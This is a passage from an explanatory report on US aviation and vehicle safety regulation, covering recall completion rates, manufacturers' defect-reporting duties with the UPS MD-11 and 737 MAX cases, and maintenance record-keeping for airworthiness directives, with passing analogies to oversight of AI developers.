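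| --- | --- | --- |
| All vehicle types, recalls begun in 2021 | After five quarters of reports | 61.5% |
| All vehicle types, 2022 | Same | 72.7% |
| All vehicle types, 2023 | Same | 67.0% |
| All vehicle types, 2024 | Same | 73.4% |
| Light vehicles from major manufacturers, 2010–2022 | Fifth quarter | 61% |
| Takata air bags | January 2024 | Almost 80% |
| Tesla power windows, a software repair (1,096,762 cars) | Eighth quarter | 99.3% |
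| Tesla rear-seat bolts, a workshop repair (3,470 cars) | Eighth quarter | 74.3% |

After more than a year of letters and offers of free repairs, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of recalled vehicles are usually still unrepaired. The real figures could be somewhat different, because NHTSA cannot independently check the counts that manufacturers send it.

GAO reviewed the research and interviewed 27 organizations, which most often mentioned convenience as a factor in whether owners get recalled cars repaired. A repair may mean a long trip to a dealer and a day without the car. Many owners also don't think the defect is dangerous, or never get the recall letter because they moved or bought the car second-hand. Some expect the dealer to try to sell them other work.

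Persistence raises repair rates. The best-known example is the recall of Takata's air bag inflators, which caused 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States. Under orders from NHTSA, car manufacturers contacted owners at least once a month and offered loaner cars, towing and repairs at home, which brought the repair rate to almost 80 percent. Maryland used a cheaper method, printing open recalls on more than a million registration renewal notices. Owners had fixed about 37 percent of those recalls by the end of the program, and almost half of the repairs were for recalls at least two years old.

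None of this forces an owner to do anything. GAO surveyed manufacturers, state officials and safety groups about how to raise completion rates. The five measures they most wanted the government to prioritize concerned notices, parts, repair channels and data, and none would place a duty on private owners.

The comparison with aviation only partly supports the idea that binding car owners would close the gap. Airlines employ maintenance staff and have far fewer vehicles to keep track of, and even small private aircraft normally go through an annual inspection by a qualified mechanic. A legal duty on tens of millions of drivers might not achieve much if nobody checked that they complied.

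Such a duty would also burden drivers heavily whenever the manufacturer was late with a remedy. Between 2021 and 2025, according to NHTSA, manufacturers took more than two months to offer a final remedy for recalls covering 47 percent of recalled vehicles, or about 70 million. A rule like section 39.7 would have made it illegal to drive those vehicles until a remedy was available. Late remedies also lower the share of vehicles that are eventually repaired. NHTSA found that recalls typically reached roughly 80 percent completion when the remedy came within 60 days, but roughly 50 percent when it took a year.

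### What over-the-air repairs change

Tesla's power windows could pinch a passenger because they did not always reverse properly when something was in the way. Tesla fixed this with a software update sent over the internet, and almost every car got it. When Tesla had to check the bolts in some rear seats, which required a workshop visit, about a quarter of the cars were still outstanding after two years. The gap of 25 percentage points between two recalls by the same company is consistent with what NHTSA officials told GAO, that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. However, NHTSA warns against comparing recalls with each other, because parts shortages and other circumstances differ.

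In 2025, NHTSA counted 4.4 million vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied partly or fully over the air, about 15 percent of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled that year. The number was down from 6.8 million in 2024.

Remote updates give the manufacturer back some of the control it gave up when it sold the car. A duty on the manufacturer alone can then achieve nearly as much as a duty on every owner, at much lower cost. The main reason for binding users therefore weakens as makers gain remote control over their products, which will matter for AI models that run only on their developers' computers.

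An update can't replace a cracked part, and a manufacturer that can send software to a car may not be able to stop the owner from driving it. The A320 repair was also a software change, but Airbus could write it and not install it, because a mechanic had to do that on board each aircraft.

### Who pays for the manufacturer's mistake?

Part 39 does not require manufacturers to fix defects for free, as carmakers must. An airline that bought an aircraft in good faith may have to pay for the labor, the parts and the days out of service needed to correct somebody else's error. This seems unfair, and it could also make aircraft less safe in the long run, because a manufacturer that does not pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them.

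The usual reply is that an AD determines who must act, and that who pays in the end depends on other arrangements. A warranty may cover the work on a newer aircraft. The FAA often mentions this in its AD cost estimates, and adds that it does not control warranty coverage. Leases commonly divide the cost between the airline and the owner. The airline might pay the first $100,000 of an expensive modification and split the rest with the owner according to how many years of the lease remain. Large buyers can also negotiate support terms before they order.

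Manufacturers can pay operators substantial compensation. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day with an emergency AD. That April the airline's parent company, Alaska Air Group, told investors that Boeing had paid it about $160 million in the first quarter as initial compensation for the accident and the grounding.

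That payment shows that the legal duty and the final bill can fall on different companies, but not that they usually do. Alaska is a large Boeing customer and could point to a well-publicized accident. The owner of an Ercoupe has no warranty, no fleet order to negotiate with, and no original manufacturer to ask. For owners like that, the objection stands, and the best available answer is that the aircraft is dangerous whoever is at fault. Congress could require manufacturers to pay, as it did for cars, and still require operators to comply.

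### When does it make sense to bind somebody other than the wrongdoer?

Legal scholars have a general theory about this. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He calls a private party a gatekeeper if it can disrupt the misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as when an auditor refuses to sign a company's accounts.

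Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability was likely to work under four conditions, and operators under an AD meet them fairly well:

- **Practicable penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough to prevent serious misconduct.** A fine may make a manufacturer more careful with its next design, but it does nothing about the defective aircraft already in service.
- **Gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to step in.** Operators have strong reasons to avoid crashes, but some still put off safety work, as with the Cessna whose fuel gauges nobody had checked.
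- **Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the harm, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer.** A dishonest client can look for a more obliging lawyer. A defective aircraft cannot escape an AD in this way, because any new American operator is bound too.
- **Gatekeepers can detect the problem at reasonable cost.** The AD names the affected models and describes the defect, so operators don't have to discover it themselves. This is least true of heavily altered aircraft.

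The theory doesn't fit perfectly. A design error is often an honest mistake rather than misconduct, and an airline profits directly from its flights, while an auditor only collects a fee. An airline that ignores an AD in force is also a wrongdoer itself, so operators are gatekeepers only with respect to the original defect.

Regulators could also require the manufacturer to enforce the rules. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with other businesses, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. This helps an agency with few staff oversee more businesses, but a badly designed scheme also gives private firms a lot of power with little accountability.

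Contracts with the manufacturer would be a poor way to make aircraft operators comply. An aircraft may have several owners over its life, and a later owner may have no contract with the manufacturer. Where a contract exists, the manufacturer would have to threaten its own customers, who may be deciding whether to buy more aircraft from it.

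## What must the manufacturer report and supply?

An airline has to obey an AD, but somebody first has to notice that the same part is failing on different airlines' aircraft. The manufacturer is usually best placed to notice this because it hears from many operators, so federal law gives manufacturers their own duties, each triggered by a different event.

| Duty | Source | What starts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
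| Report certain failures and defects to the FAA | 14 CFR 21.3 | The company determines that a failure has caused a listed event, or that a defect could |
| Submit design changes and give operators the data | 14 CFR 21.99 | The FAA issues an AD and requests design changes |
| Disclose safety-critical information about airliners | 49 U.S.C. 44704(e) | An application for approval, and later discoveries |
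| Run a safety management system | 14 CFR part 5 | Holding both the type certificate and the production certificate for a product |
| Develop particular safety improvements by a set date | 14 CFR part 26 | The date in the rule |

### The list of reportable events

The FAA adopted section 21.3 in November 1970. Some commenters wanted to rely instead on manufacturers' existing relationships with their customers and on closer contact with the FAA. The FAA answered that it wanted both, but that neither could replace a rule.

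The duty to report applies to holders of type certificates, including the supplemental certificates that cover modifications, and to companies licensed to use them. It also applies to companies with FAA approval to make replacement parts or standard equipment. All of them must report a failure, malfunction or defect in something they manufactured if they determine that it has resulted in one of 13 listed events. They must also report a defect that has left their quality system if they determine that it could result in one of those events.

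The list includes:

- fires caused by a system or equipment failure;
- toxic gases in the cockpit or cabin;
- an engine failure;
- a significant defect in the aircraft's primary structure that arises from fatigue, corrosion or insufficient strength;
- a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft;
- the loss of more than one electrical generating system or hydraulic system on the same flight.

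These are mostly physical events, and faulty software counts only if it causes one of them. The JetBlue A320's sudden dive would probably qualify as interference with normal control.

Even so, Airbus did not have to report it under section 21.3, which exempts products that foreign manufacturers build under a US type certificate. The regulator in the manufacturer's own country receives those reports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also exempts failures that the manufacturer determines were caused by improper maintenance or use, already reported to the FAA by somebody else, or reported to the NTSB as accidents. These exemptions still apply.

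After airlines pointed out that some of them also held design approvals and would have to report the same failure twice, the FAA added the exemption for failures already reported. The exemption saves paperwork, but an airline's report may describe only the broken part, without the manufacturer's analysis of what could break next. None of the exemptions covers a defect that escaped the quality system and could still cause a listed event.

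If an accident investigation or service report shows that a design or manufacturing defect makes a product unsafe, the manufacturer must also report the results of its own investigation if the FAA asks, under section 21.3(f). If existing aircraft need correcting, the manufacturer must send the FAA the data for an AD. The current version of section 21.3(f) took effect in April 2011 (*Code of Federal Regulations*, *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects*, 2011).

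### When does the 24-hour clock start?

The manufacturer must report within 24 hours, or on the next working day if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. But the 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer "has determined" that a reportable failure has occurred. The outline in the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* puts collecting, monitoring and investigating safety events before the decision on whether to report them. Section 21.3 sets no deadline for those earlier steps.

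Suppose an airline finds a cracked fitting on March 1 and tells the manufacturer on March 5. The manufacturer's engineers ask for the part, test it, and conclude on September 10 that fatigue caused the crack and that the defect is significant. A report to the FAA on September 11 is on time, even though the airline found the crack more than six months earlier. If the engineers wrongly conclude that the crack is insignificant, the manufacturer never has to report it.

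A manufacturer that stalls on purpose still takes a risk, because the FAA could use evidence such as internal emails to argue that the company reached its conclusion earlier than it admits. The FAA would find it much harder to punish an engineer who honestly reached the wrong conclusion.

One reason to let manufacturers decide is that they receive many reports about worn and broken parts, most of which don't point to a dangerous design. If the reporting deadline ran from the first phone call about a problem, the FAA would get more reports with less analysis in each. But letting manufacturers decide means that the company with the most to lose from an AD also judges whether the regulator needs to know about the problem. Legislators face the same choice when they write incident-reporting laws for AI developers.

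The European rule, 21.A.3A, sets a longer deadline but a lower threshold. A design approval holder must report anything that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. The report is due within 72 hours of identifying the possible unsafe condition, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. The holder must also run a system for collecting and analyzing reports of failures. Britain kept the 72-hour rule after leaving the European Union, but reports there go to its Civil Aviation Authority instead of EASA.

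The word "possible" means that a European manufacturer has to report while it is still unsure. But the manufacturer is still the one identifying the problem, and under either set of rules it has nothing to report if it is confident that a failure is harmless. The duty to run an analysis system is probably more useful against misplaced confidence, since a regulator can inspect the system without first proving that a particular report was late.

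### The engine mount on the UPS MD-11

On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 built in 1991, climbed about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. Boeing has been responsible for the design since it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

The engine hung from the wing on a structure called a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs side by side held a spherical bearing, a ball inside a steel ring called a race. The race had a lubrication groove on its inner surface. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started at the edge of the groove, around its whole circumference, and spread until the race split in two. The split race no longer shared the load evenly between the lugs, so they cracked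 too, and both broke as the aircraft lifted its nose.

Investigators found that operators had discovered ten broken races on other MD-11s before the crash. The chronology below comes from Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026).

| Date | What came to light | What Boeing did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | An operator reported a race broken in half and a bent lug | Recommended replacing the bearing at once and the surrounding bulkhead later; left no evidence of a formal safety review |
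| August 2007 | FedEx reported a broken race to the FAA | Approved the bearing's replacement, possibly without knowing that the old one had broken |
| September 2007 | A maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug | Held a formal safety review and told the FAA this was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | | Sent operators a service letter recommending a new bearing without the groove, but did not mention the cracked lug |
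| By early 2009 | Three more reports arrived, one of them with lug damage | Added a UPS case to the 2007 review |
| February 2011 | | Updated the letter, again without mentioning lug damage |
| December 2022 | A race broke on a FedEx aircraft | Received no report, and neither did the FAA |

Five of the ten failures were reported only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both, and one to neither, so nobody outside the individual airlines had the full record. NTSB member Tom Chapman said at the board's May 2026 hearing that the FAA should have received all ten reports (NTD, *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*, 2026). FAA officials testified that the four they received, spread over years, weren't enough to show a trend.

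Boeing's central mistake was believing that if one lug broke, the other would hold. It also expected mechanics to spot a broken race in time, because two alternating kinds of visual inspection meant someone looked at the mount every 30 months. UPS had set both inspections at 72 months, according to AVweb, and its contractor had last done them in 2021.

#### Did Boeing break the reporting rule?

Section 21.3 covers a "significant aircraft primary structural defect or failure" caused by fatigue. The MD-11's certification analysis had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* describes the dispute at the hearing over whether the bearing should have been included. Boeing could argue that a broken bearing was not a reportable structural failure, though that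 argument is much weaker for the bent lug in 2002 and the cracked one in 2007.

Boeing did tell the FAA about the September 2007 case, so the complaint there is about the report's contents. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that information about an actual crack in the lug never entered the formal review, and that the decision might have been very different if it had. The 2002 case looks worse because there is no sign of any review, but Boeing no longer has its analysis from then. Scott Hirsch, a Boeing director, testified that he did not understand how his predecessors had decided, and that "sitting here today, they would be COSP-reportable."

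COSP is Boeing's continued operational safety program, which it formally agreed with the FAA in 2005. Hirsch's concession concerns that agreement, which differs from section 21.3 and did not exist in 2002. Section 21.3 also depends on what the company determined at the time, and Boeing seems never to have determined that it had a reportable failure. So section 21.3 arguably applied, particularly in 2002, but the NTSB has not found that Boeing breached it.

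A shorter deadline would not have helped with the 2007 report, because Boeing's engineers had already reached the wrong conclusion. The FAA would have been more likely to notice the error if the rule had required manufacturers to send the physical findings even when they judged them harmless. But this would have given the FAA more to read, and Boeing already submits about 4,000 reports a year under its program. The FAA treats about half of them as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to ADs.

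#### What UPS knew

Boeing wrote in its 2011 letter that a bearing failure would not create a "safety of flight" condition. It recommended the redesigned bearing when an old one wore out, but did not forbid fitting another of the old type. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, who pointed out that in a 1980 bulletin McDonnell Douglas had called failures of the bearing race a safety-of-flight condition.

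UPS told investigators that it relied on Boeing's assessment. Boeing had added an improved inspection to the maintenance manual but never to the planning document that airlines use to schedule required work, according to UPS's filing as described in Fox Business's *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). Boeing replied that these documents contain recommendations and that operators are responsible for building their own maintenance programs.

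Both statements describe the system accurately, but UPS's complaint about the letters is the stronger one. An airline can hardly judge how dangerous a broken bearing is if the manufacturer doesn't mention the damaged lugs. However, UPS did know that the bearing had failed on at least one of its own aircraft. The information also did not reach the people doing the work. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a mechanic at the contractor had never heard of the 2011 letter. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), a contractor executive said in a filing that UPS required checks only for corrosion, not for bearing failure.

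In 2014, Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs and other important parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA, which relies heavily on the applicant's analysis in such reviews, agreed. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights.

The FAA issued emergency ADs on November 8 and 14, 2025, according to the NTSB. UPS then inspected its 26 MD-11s, found broken races on three, and retired the fleet. FedEx resumed flying the MD-11 in May 2026 with redesigned bearings, which it must replace every 4,000 flights. The NTSB has not yet published its final report.

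### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An "AOA disagree" message is supposed to warn the pilots when the readings differ, and Boeing intended it to be standard on every aircraft. In 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, Boeing's engineers discovered that the software showed the message only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which most airlines had not.

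Boeing reviewed the problem, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in a later software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. One of the aircraft's sensors had given false readings. Indonesian investigators later listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, because it could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after earlier flights.

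This was probably not a clear breach of section 21.3. A missing warning message is not one of the 13 events. Manufacturers must also report a defect that could cause one of those events, but Boeing had determined that this defect was harmless. The FAA rated the issue as low risk when Boeing finally explained it, but added that communicating with operators earlier would have reduced confusion.

Boeing's duty as a builder is easier to apply. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, wrote to Congress in July 2019 that the message had not been necessary for certification, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing produced. On that view, Boeing delivered aircraft that did not conform to their approved design, which is a manufacturing violation even if the defect was not reportable.

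#### The disclosure duty of 2020

In December 2020, Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, 49 U.S.C. 44704(e), requires the FAA to obtain safety-critical information from anyone who holds or applies for a type certificate for an airliner. This includes the details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a crew command. It also includes any failure that the company anticipates or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic.

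The duty continues after approval, so the company must also disclose anything it discovers that would materially change an earlier submission. A company that knowingly violates the provision faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, separate from the general limits on FAA fines.

The provision is aimed at MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes, and would cover it well. It fits the disagree alert less easily, since a warning message doesn't steer the aircraft. It also might not have covered the MD-11 problem, because it applies only to information a company knowingly withholds, and Boeing had concluded that the bearing failure was not dangerous.

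#### Safety management systems

In 2024, the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems from airlines to many manufacturers. The rule covers companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product. They must look for hazards, assess how likely and how severe the consequences are, put controls in place, and check that the controls work. They must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards.

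Section 5.57 requires a company that identifies a hazard in the operating environment to notify others who could deal with it and who contribute to the safety of the company's products. This goes further than section 21.3, which provides only for reports to the FAA. In a case like the MD-11, section 5.57 might require a manufacturer that recognized cracked lugs as a hazard to tell airlines about them without waiting for an AD.

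That still depends on the manufacturer's judgment, but the FAA can also examine how the manufacturer reached it. An inspector could ask why nobody had compared the 2002 and 2007 lug damage, or why the company had not kept its analysis. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether inspectors will ask such questions often enough to matter.

### Supplying the repair

Once an AD exists, section 21.99 also requires the type certificate holder to submit suitable design changes for approval if the FAA finds that they are needed to correct the unsafe condition and asks for them. After the FAA approves the changes, the holder must make the descriptive data available to all operators of the product.

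The manufacturer has often done the work before the AD comes out, as Airbus had for the A320. Section 21.99 matters more when a manufacturer is slow or reluctant, because it lets the FAA demand a design change instead of waiting for one. The agency can issue the AD first and ask for a permanent correction afterward.

Section 21.99 requires the manufacturer to provide information, but not to make enough parts, deliver them by a certain date, or supply them for free. An operator may have approved drawings and still be unable to fly because the parts are out of stock. If a manufacturer ignores the FAA's request, it may face enforcement action, but the operator must still comply with the AD in the meantime.

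#### Boeing's late fuel-tank instructions

A rule with a fixed date is much easier to enforce. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, killing all 230 people on board. Twelve years later, the FAA required manufacturers to develop ways to make fuel tanks less flammable on several existing models. The manufacturers had to submit the design changes and service instructions by December 27, 2010, so that airlines could meet their own later deadlines for modifying their aircraft.

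Boeing was about ten months late with the instructions for the 747 and more than 13 months late with those for the 757. In July 2012 the FAA proposed a civil penalty of $13.57 million and said the delay affected more than 380 aircraft registered in the United States. The airlines could not start the modification without the instructions, so each month of delay left them less time to complete it.

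Boeing settled in December 2015 for $12 million. The settlement also resolved other allegations, including one about its response to a supplier's badly shaped fasteners, so the total does not show how much Boeing paid for the late instructions alone. Boeing also promised to improve its compliance systems and faced up to $24 million more if it did not. In February 2021 it paid $5.4 million of that for missing some of its targets.

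Of the three Boeing cases, this is the clearest allegation that the company breached a duty to supply something. The duty came from part 26, not section 21.99, because no AD was involved. The FAA had to prove only that Boeing missed the deadline for supplying the documents, so Boeing's opinion of the danger posed by the tanks was irrelevant.

### Fines and lawsuits

Penalties for breaking section 21.3 seem to be rare. Boeing's largest recent settlements with the FAA concerned other duties. In May 2021, for example, the company agreed to pay at least $17 million over unapproved sensors and possibly substandard wing parts on 737s. The rarity is probably due partly to the wording of section 21.3, which would require the FAA to prove what a company had determined and when. The agency also needs manufacturers to keep talking to it, and might worry that fines for late reports would make them more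 guarded.

People injured in crashes generally can't sue a manufacturer simply for breaking an FAA regulation, but they can try to use the violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Jill Sikkelee tried this after her husband died in a Cessna 172 crash in 2005. She argued, among other things, that the engine manufacturer Lycoming had violated section 21.3 by not reporting carburetor problems to the FAA. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the reporting claim but let her pursue claims that the engine's design was defective. It is often easier to argue that a product was badly designed than that an earlier report would have led the FAA to act in time.

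Section 21.3 can determine whether the manufacturer of an older private aircraft can be sued. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally bars lawsuits against the manufacturers of small aircraft once the aircraft or the part in question is 18 years old. The bar does not apply if the manufacturer knowingly withheld required information from the FAA that was material and connected to the accident. Plaintiffs can cite section 21.3 to show that the information was required.

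That act does not cover airliners or large freighters, so it is no obstacle to the MD-11 families' lawsuits. WDRB's *New lawsuit in deadly Louisville plane crash accuses UPS, Boeing* reports one of these, which also names General Electric and the maintenance contractor. Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, a Louisville judge ordered Boeing and the other defendants to give the plaintiffs the documents the defendants had supplied to the NTSB. These could show what Boeing's engineers had concluded about the broken bearings, and when, but a protective order will keep them from the public.

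## How do maintenance records show whether an aircraft complies?

An aircraft that complies with an AD often looks like one that doesn't. An A320 flight-control computer looks the same after a mechanic loads the older software, and an inspection that finds nothing wrong may leave no mark. Owners, buyers, mechanics and FAA inspectors therefore depend heavily on paperwork. Some of it comes from whoever does the work, and the rest from the owner or operator.

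### The mechanic's entry and the owner's list

Under section 43.9, anyone who works on an aircraft must describe the work in its maintenance record and give the date they finished it. The person who approves the work adds a signature, a certificate number and the kind of certificate. Nobody may approve the aircraft for return to service before this entry is made. According to the current text on eCFR, the signature counts as approval only for the work performed, so a mechanic who signs for a new tire has not confirmed that the aircraft complies with its ADs.

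eCFR's *§ 91.417 Maintenance records* requires the owner or operator to keep a separate list with the current status of every applicable AD. Airlines record their work under part 121 instead of section 43.9, and section 121.380 requires them to keep a similar list.

| | Work entry | Inspection entry | AD status list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Section 43.9 | Section 43.11 | Section 91.417(a)(2)(v); section 121.380 for airlines |
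| Who makes it | Whoever does the work | Whoever approves or rejects the aircraft after a required inspection | The owner or operator |
| What it covers | One job | The aircraft's condition on one day | Every applicable AD, as of now |
| How long a private owner keeps it | Until someone repeats or supersedes the work, or for one year | Same | As long as they own the aircraft; it then goes to the buyer |

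Section 91.405 also requires the owner or operator to ensure that mechanics make their entries. If a mechanic replaces a hose as an AD requires but forgets to write it down, the mechanic has broken section 43.9 and the owner has probably broken section 91.405, even though the hose is fine.

The FAA (2025) explains both sets of duties in one non-binding advisory circular, AC 43-9D. The repair stations' association, ARSA, wanted two circulars. In November 2024 it sent the FAA a draft for owners, AC 91-417, *Part 91 Maintenance and Inspection Records*, and a shorter AC 43-9D for mechanics. According to ARSA's *Mid-Month Member Asked*, the association fought hard for its version of AC 43-9D without success.

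ARSA had a point, because the combined circular is confusing about who records what. The FAA first explains that section 43.9 does not require mechanics to record AD status, but then tells mechanics who carry out an AD to include the same items. The regulation supports the first statement. A mechanic should still write down the AD number, because the owner's list is much harder to verify without it.

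### What the status list must show

For each AD, the list must include:

- **The AD number.**
- **The revision date.** This is the effective date of the AD's latest amendment or, for an emergency AD, the date the FAA issued it.
- **The method of compliance.** A concise description of what somebody did is enough. If the AD allows several methods, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Management Process* (2012) advises operators to specify which one they used. For an alternative method (AMOC), they should describe it and keep a copy of the FAA's approval.
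- **The time and date of the next action**, if the AD is recurring.

Section 91.417 does not require a signature on this list. The FAA warns operators not to confuse the list with the record of accomplishment, which describes the work and identifies the person who did it.

Many deadlines depend on flight hours, so the list is accurate only if the hours are counted correctly. Time in service runs from the moment the aircraft leaves the ground until it touches down. Some meters start when the electrical power or oil pressure comes on, so they overstate it slightly. The FAA does not accept a meter reading alone as the record. When a failed meter is replaced, for example, someone must write down the aircraft's hours and the meter reading to keep the count continuous.

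### An invented example

The AD, aircraft and dates in this example are invented. The AD takes effect on January 10, 2024, and requires an inspection of a wing bolt within 500 flight hours and another no more than 500 hours after each inspection.

| Date | Aircraft's total hours | What happens | Correct status | May it fly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 10, 2024 | 3,000 | The AD takes effect | First inspection due by 3,500 hours | Yes |
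| September 4, 2024 | 3,480 | A mechanic inspects the bolt and makes the first entry | Next due by 3,980 | Yes |
| June 20, 2025 | 3,980 | Nobody inspects the bolt | Due before the next flight | No |
| July 18, 2025 | 4,010 | A mechanic inspects the bolt and makes the second entry | Next due by 4,510 | Yes |
| March 5, 2026 | 4,500 | A mechanic inspects the bolt and makes the third entry | Next due by 5,000 | Yes |

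The owner let the aircraft fly for 30 hours past the deadline. If those hours were 15 two-hour flights, the owner committed 15 violations of section 39.7. The July inspection made the next flight legal but did not erase those violations.

All three entries are true, yet a reader could easily overlook the missed interval. Section 43.9 does not require the mechanic to record the aircraft's total hours, so the second entry may give only the date. The status list has to show only the current position, which from March 2026 is that the next inspection is due by 5,000 hours. To find the missed interval, a reader would have to work out the hours at the first two inspections, but the owner was allowed to discard the first entry once the mechanic repeated the work in July 2025.

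The FAA suggests a form for AD records that would show the second inspection was late. It has one column for the deadline and another for the aircraft's hours when the work was done, so the row for that inspection would list 3,980 next to 4,010. But the form is optional, and the rules allow a record that doesn't show the inspection was late.

### How long the records last, and who holds them

When an AD requires a single repair, section 91.417 lets a private owner discard the mechanic's signed entry after a year, as long as the owner keeps the status list. Discarding it would be unwise, because a buyer or inspector who doubted the list would have no signed entry to check it against.

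When an owner sells the aircraft, sections 91.417 and 91.419 require the owner to give the buyer the AD status list. The FAA advises buyers to ask for the records before they commit, and says many have an unbiased mechanic examine them. It also suggests keeping separate AD records for engines and propellers, so that a part's history can go with it if it is moved to another aircraft.

Leasing can separate the owner from the records. In AC 43-9D, the FAA warns owners that they may be responsible for unmet ADs on aircraft they lease to foreign operators, and advises them to cover this in the lease. A bank that leases out an airliner would be wise to ask for regular copies of the AD status list, because it may not otherwise know what work the airline has done.

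Owners and operators must show their records to the FAA or the NTSB, but section 91.417 does not require them to file the AD status list with either agency. The FAA receives some maintenance records automatically. A mechanic who performs a major repair or alteration generally has to send a form to the agency's registration branch in Oklahoma City within 48 hours of the aircraft's approval for return to service. But many ADs require only an inspection or a minor replacement, so the FAA often has to ask to find out whether an aircraft complies. A regulator that relied on records of AI deployments might have the same problem.

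### What happens when an inspector finds an unmet AD?

Section 43.15 makes AD compliance part of a private aircraft's annual inspection, and that check naturally starts with the owner's status list. ARSA's draft circular emphasizes that mechanics need access to this list.

If the inspector finds an overdue AD, the aircraft fails the inspection. Under section 43.11, the inspector records this in the logbook and gives the owner or lessee a signed and dated list of everything that made the aircraft unairworthy. The owner must keep that list until somebody has repaired the defects and approved the aircraft for return to service.

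According to the FAA, an inspector who lists an aircraft's defects in effect declares the rest of the aircraft airworthy. An inspector who lists a worn tire but overlooks an unmet AD therefore falsely reassures the owner.

Inspectors no longer have to send copies of these lists to the FAA's local office. So if the invented aircraft had gone in for its annual inspection on July 1, 2025, the inspector would have had to tell the owner, but not the FAA, about the missed deadline. This makes it less risky for owners to take an overdue aircraft to a mechanic, but the FAA may never learn about flights that already broke the rule.

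### Can the records be electronic?

An owner may keep maintenance records in any understandable format that preserves continuity, includes the required contents and accepts new entries and signatures. Many owners buy commercial software that reminds them when work is due. The FAA calls these programs excellent for scheduling, but warns in AC 43-9D that they "usually do not meet the requirements" for maintenance records. A missing signature is one possible reason. The owner or operator must fix such gaps and cannot delegate that responsibility to the software company.

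Scanning and uploading complete paper records is a simple way to make them searchable and protect them from a hangar fire, and the FAA accepts that operators can do this.

Electronic records are easier to change without leaving a trace, and the FAA has dealt with this for one document, Form 8130-3. A repair station or airline can issue this certificate for a part after working on it, and the form may list the ADs that the part complies with. When someone issues a corrected electronic version, the system must also keep the original data. The same practice would be useful for AD status lists. In the invented example, it would have preserved the old 3,980-hour deadline after the owner updated the list.

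### How the FAA wants operators to manage ADs

A private owner with one small aircraft can keep track of its ADs on a few sheets of paper. An airline may have to carry out the same AD on hundreds of aircraft at several maintenance bases, and a mistake in the instructions would then affect all of them. The FAA's 2012 circular on AD management recommends a process with six elements:

1. **Planning.** The airline works out which aircraft the AD covers, assigns the work, and checks whether earlier repairs make an AMOC necessary.
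2. **Support.** Engineers turn the AD into work cards for mechanics and compare them with the AD paragraph by paragraph.
3. **Provisioning.** The airline obtains parts and tools, and reserves enough time and qualified staff.
4. **Implementing.** Mechanics do the work.
5. **Recording.** The airline documents the work and preferably also the decisions behind it.
6. **Auditing.** Staff check later that the aircraft still comply.

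The FAA also suggests "silent prototyping," in which a technician tries out the work card on the first aircraft while the card's author watches without helping. If the technician has to guess what a step means, the author can rewrite the card before mechanics use it on the rest of the fleet.

When an AD's deadline is years away, the airline should put a placeholder task into its scheduling system at once. It should also make sure that its spare parts comply, because a mechanic who installs an old part could make a compliant aircraft noncompliant again.

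FAA inspectors may attend the planning meetings if the airline invites them, but their presence does not mean the agency has approved the plan.

### When the records and the aircraft disagree

An aircraft can comply with every AD but have no records to prove it, for example because a flood destroyed them. The owner can reconstruct the total flight hours from repair shops' files and other documents. If gaps remain, the FAA generally accepts a notarized statement with a best estimate, except when AD compliance depends on the number of hours.

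Reconstructing the AD history is harder because mechanics may have to inspect the aircraft in detail to establish what earlier mechanics did, and sometimes have to do the work again. Repeating the work wastes money if the original repair was sound, but the alternative would be to trust an owner's memory. Missing or inadequate records may also invalidate the aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

In an enforcement case, a missing entry can count heavily against the owner. Ronald Whitley's records showed no recent check of his floatplane's seat rails. Someone could have checked them every year without recording it, but an owner who argues this has little evidence for it.

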